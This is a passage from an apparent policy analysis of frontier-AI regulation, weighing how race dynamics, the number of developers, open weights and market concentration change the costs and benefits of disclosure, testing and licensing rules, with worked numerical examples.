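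The same model suggests that safety rules may reduce risk by less than expected. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. If every option in the worked example lost 30% of its risk reduction this way, disclosure would rank first with a net benefit of 45, testing would fall to 35, and licensing would have a net cost of 40.

### Why rivalry might not lead to a race

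These models mostly assume that being first is extremely valuable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. They write about rival countries, but the doubt applies to companies too. Halving the advantage of arriving early in Gan's model lowers the risk with three labs from 75% to 49%.

Followers may therefore improve safety. If an open-weight developer can match the leader's model within six months and compete away its profits, the leader has less reason to rush. A rule that shut out followers would make the lead more valuable and might speed up the race. Gan doesn't model followers this way, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it works against the usual conclusion that fewer competitors are safer.

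Firms may also hold back because they fear the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Suppose the firms start level with the safety threshold, racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety advances half as fast as capability could. Both firms are then better off keeping pace with safety if racing carries more than about a 5% yearly chance of disaster. In equilibrium, firms race when the danger is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either when it is moderate.

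*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that rational actors deploy too early under a wider range of conditions when the shared danger is greater. Dziuda argues that firms race despite the danger because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm that slows down can persuade a rival to do the same. If it can't, slowing down reduces its chance of winning and adds little safety.

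The models also give different results on disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a large hidden lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react seems more realistic for an industry that releases new models every few months. But to react, firms would need to see each other's progress, and the confidential reports that California and New York require go only to the government.

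Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the condition. The researchers had predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis, people took more risks after their opponent did and when falling behind.

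This is weak evidence about companies, since the risk in the experiment was private and every race had two players. But it suggests a licence that puts a startup another three months behind could make that startup more reckless, even if the leader becomes more relaxed.

### More developers, more chances of a careless one

Additional developers can increase risk even if none of them rushes. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which can then win the race. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

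The argument depends on who the entrants are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, even though it adds a competitor. Excluding developers for weak security reduces the danger much more directly than excluding them because they lack $25 million to pay for a review and the wait.

### Shared failures and concentrated power

A market with very few developers has its own dangers. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs notes that competition makes markets more resilient because buyers don't depend on a handful of producers.

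Suppose each AI model has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that makes it unusable for a week. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that they all lose it at once. If they divide equally among four models with unrelated flaws, there is about a 4% chance that a quarter of them lose theirs, and almost no chance that all do. The average number of affected hospitals is the same. Four models are safer if a nationwide failure is more than four times as bad as a failure at a quarter of the hospitals, which seems likely, because patients can go to another hospital only if its model still works.

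Four models are worse than one when the threat is someone looking for help with a weapon. If each model's safeguards have a 1% chance of failing, the attacker has about a 4% chance of finding a model that will help. So competition may make misuse easier, even though it makes the supply of AI more reliable for hospitals, which need at least one working model.

Counting companies can exaggerate the benefit of competition. Ten startups that fine-tune the same Qwen model may all inherit its flaws, and four independent developers that rent the same data centre could all go offline at once.

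A dominant developer could also become too important to punish. Officials can suspend a model they find dangerous if it has a quarter of the market, because its customers can move to a rival, but they may hesitate if every bank and hospital depends on it. Licensing and testing both require officials to be able to credibly threaten to stop a model, so a rule that eliminated rival developers would weaken its own enforcement.

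The larger fear is that one company, or a government that controlled it, could use very capable AI to escape the control of courts, voters and competitors. This could do as much damage as the catastrophes the rules are meant to prevent, and an agency that counted only one of these dangers would be misled. Keeping a tenth developer in business would do little to prevent this, but stopping a fall from two frontier companies to one might do a lot. Licensing would also concentrate power in the agency that decides who may build the most capable models.

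### Open weights and safety research

If outside researchers' work on open weights makes other models safer, a rule that stops companies from publishing weights loses some of its safety benefit.

In the worked example, suppose that research on open weights would have prevented 5% of the $600 million of harm that remains under licensing. Losing that research would cost $30 million a year, lowering licensing's net benefit from $80 million to $50 million. If the expected harm were ten times as high, the loss would be $300 million, but licensing's net benefit would still exceed testing's by about $1,000 million.

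The 5% is a guess, and it may be too high for a rule that applies only to the newest models. Researchers could still study last year's weights, and some useful work needs no frontier model at all. *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, used small models trained for the study. The rule would do more harm if dangerous behaviour appeared only in the newest models, or if companies stopped publishing weights for models of any size to avoid legal trouble. The agency would also have to weigh the lost research against the harm from releases that nobody can withdraw.

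Gan makes a different argument for openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Actual open-weight releases fall far short of this because developers publish late, keep some research private, and can publish a model's weights without explaining how they trained it. Gan also points out that published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

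### What a monopolist already holds back

Fewer competitors can also reduce harm by raising prices. The economist James Buchanan's *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) makes the general point that a monopolist restricts output to keep its price high, which also reduces any harm its product does to outsiders. A tax meant to correct that harm can then make society worse off.

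Suppose a company can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q, and each unit costs 2 to produce and causes 3 in harm to outsiders. Society does best if the company sells 5 units, because the fifth is worth 5 to its buyer, and its production cost and harm also total 5.

| Market | Units sold | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, no tax | 8 | 8 |
| Competition, tax of 3 a unit | 5 | 12.5 |
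| Monopoly, no tax | 4 | 12 |
| Monopoly, tax of 3 a unit | 2.5 | 9.4 |

The tax helps in the competitive market but makes things worse under monopoly, where output was already too low. If each unit did 7 of harm, however, the best output would be only 1 unit, the monopolist would sell too many, and a tax of 7 would help. O'Reilly's *Market Structure and Externalities* shows more generally that an uncompetitive market can produce either more or less pollution than is best.

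Economists have found similar effects in more detailed models. In one case modeled in *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025), emissions fall a great deal, but the loss from lower output exceeds the benefit.

For AI, the argument applies best to harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. If each lost sale prevents some harm, an agency should subtract that harm from the competition cost. In the section on Circular A-4, a 1% price rise stopped customers from buying a billion units and caused a net loss of $335 million. If each unit did 10 cents of harm to outsiders, the loss would fall to $235 million.

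Buchanan's point matters little for the largest dangers, such as the theft of a model, because they don't depend on how much a company sells. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a concentrated market is safer because its companies sell less.

### Choosing without reliable numbers

An agency can make some choices without estimating H or L. It can rule out any option that is worse for entrants than another option and no safer or cheaper. For example, it can rule out a flat fee if a fee based on revenue would raise the same money, because the flat fee is harder on startups and makes nobody safer.

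The same reasoning can lead an agency to relax a rule only where the rule does little good. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs gives the example of hearing aids, which Americans used to buy through a specialist. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration created an over-the-counter category for mild to moderate hearing loss, which let in new competitors without changing the rules for severe cases.

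Officials have to be careful about treating two options as equally safe. In the worked example, a difference of one percentage point is worth $10 million a year, which the agency might reasonably ignore. If the expected harm were ten times as large, the same difference would be worth $100 million a year, enough to outweigh most of the competition costs in the table.

For the remaining options, OMB's Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis when important effects have no reliable dollar value. The agency calculates how large an unmeasured cost would have to be to reduce the rule's net benefit to zero. In the worked example, licensing has a positive net benefit until its competition cost reaches 200. But if testing's competition cost is 40, licensing ranks below testing once its own exceeds 90. An agency that used only the first figure could justify licensing even when testing was better.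 The Circular also calls comparisons with the next best option especially useful, and they are needed here to determine which option ranks first.

A break-even value is useful only if officials can judge whether the real figure is likely to be higher. In a $100 billion market with a 33% margin, a price rise of about 0.27% causes a net loss of $90 million. Losing a small follower might not raise prices by that much. Losing one of four frontier companies could easily raise them by more, although society would save what that company would have spent on training. The agency could ask competition experts at the Justice Department or the FTC which case is more likely, as the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs suggests.

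The agency should then report how the ranking changes across a range of assumptions, as in the second table, rather than simply choose the option that ranks first under most of them. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that the expected harm is $200 million a year and a 10% chance that it is $20,000 million. The average is $2,180 million, so licensing ranks first, even though there is a 90% chance that it will be a waste of money. Reasonable officials may disagree about whether to accept that gamble, and they couldn't see it from a single figure for net benefits.

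Experience will reduce some of the uncertainty. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025), by a former head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, recommends more guidance on designing rules so that agencies can learn from the results. An agency could begin with testing, record how often the tests find serious dangers that developers then fix, and use that record to decide whether a licence would add much. Starting this way would be unwise if officials thought a catastrophe might happen before they had learned anything.

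### What the statute leaves open

An agency can choose only among options that Congress has authorised. Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to maximise net benefits "unless a statute requires another regulatory approach", and OMB asks them to explain how much discretion the law gives them. Dudley notes that courts increasingly expect agencies to show clear legal authority before they act.

If a law authorised only reports and tests, an agency using the first table would choose testing. It would still choose testing if expected harm were ten times larger and licensing ranked far ahead, though the agency could publish the comparison and ask Congress for more power. If the law required a licence, competition could still affect details the law left open, such as fees and exemptions, even when expected harm was too large for competition to change the choice between licensing and testing.

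Because only Congress can choose freely among all four options, the best time to compare them is before a bill passes. But Circular A-4 doesn't apply to Congress, and no agency has a duty to make the comparison at that stage. A legislator can therefore vote for licensing without seeing any estimate of its effect on competition.
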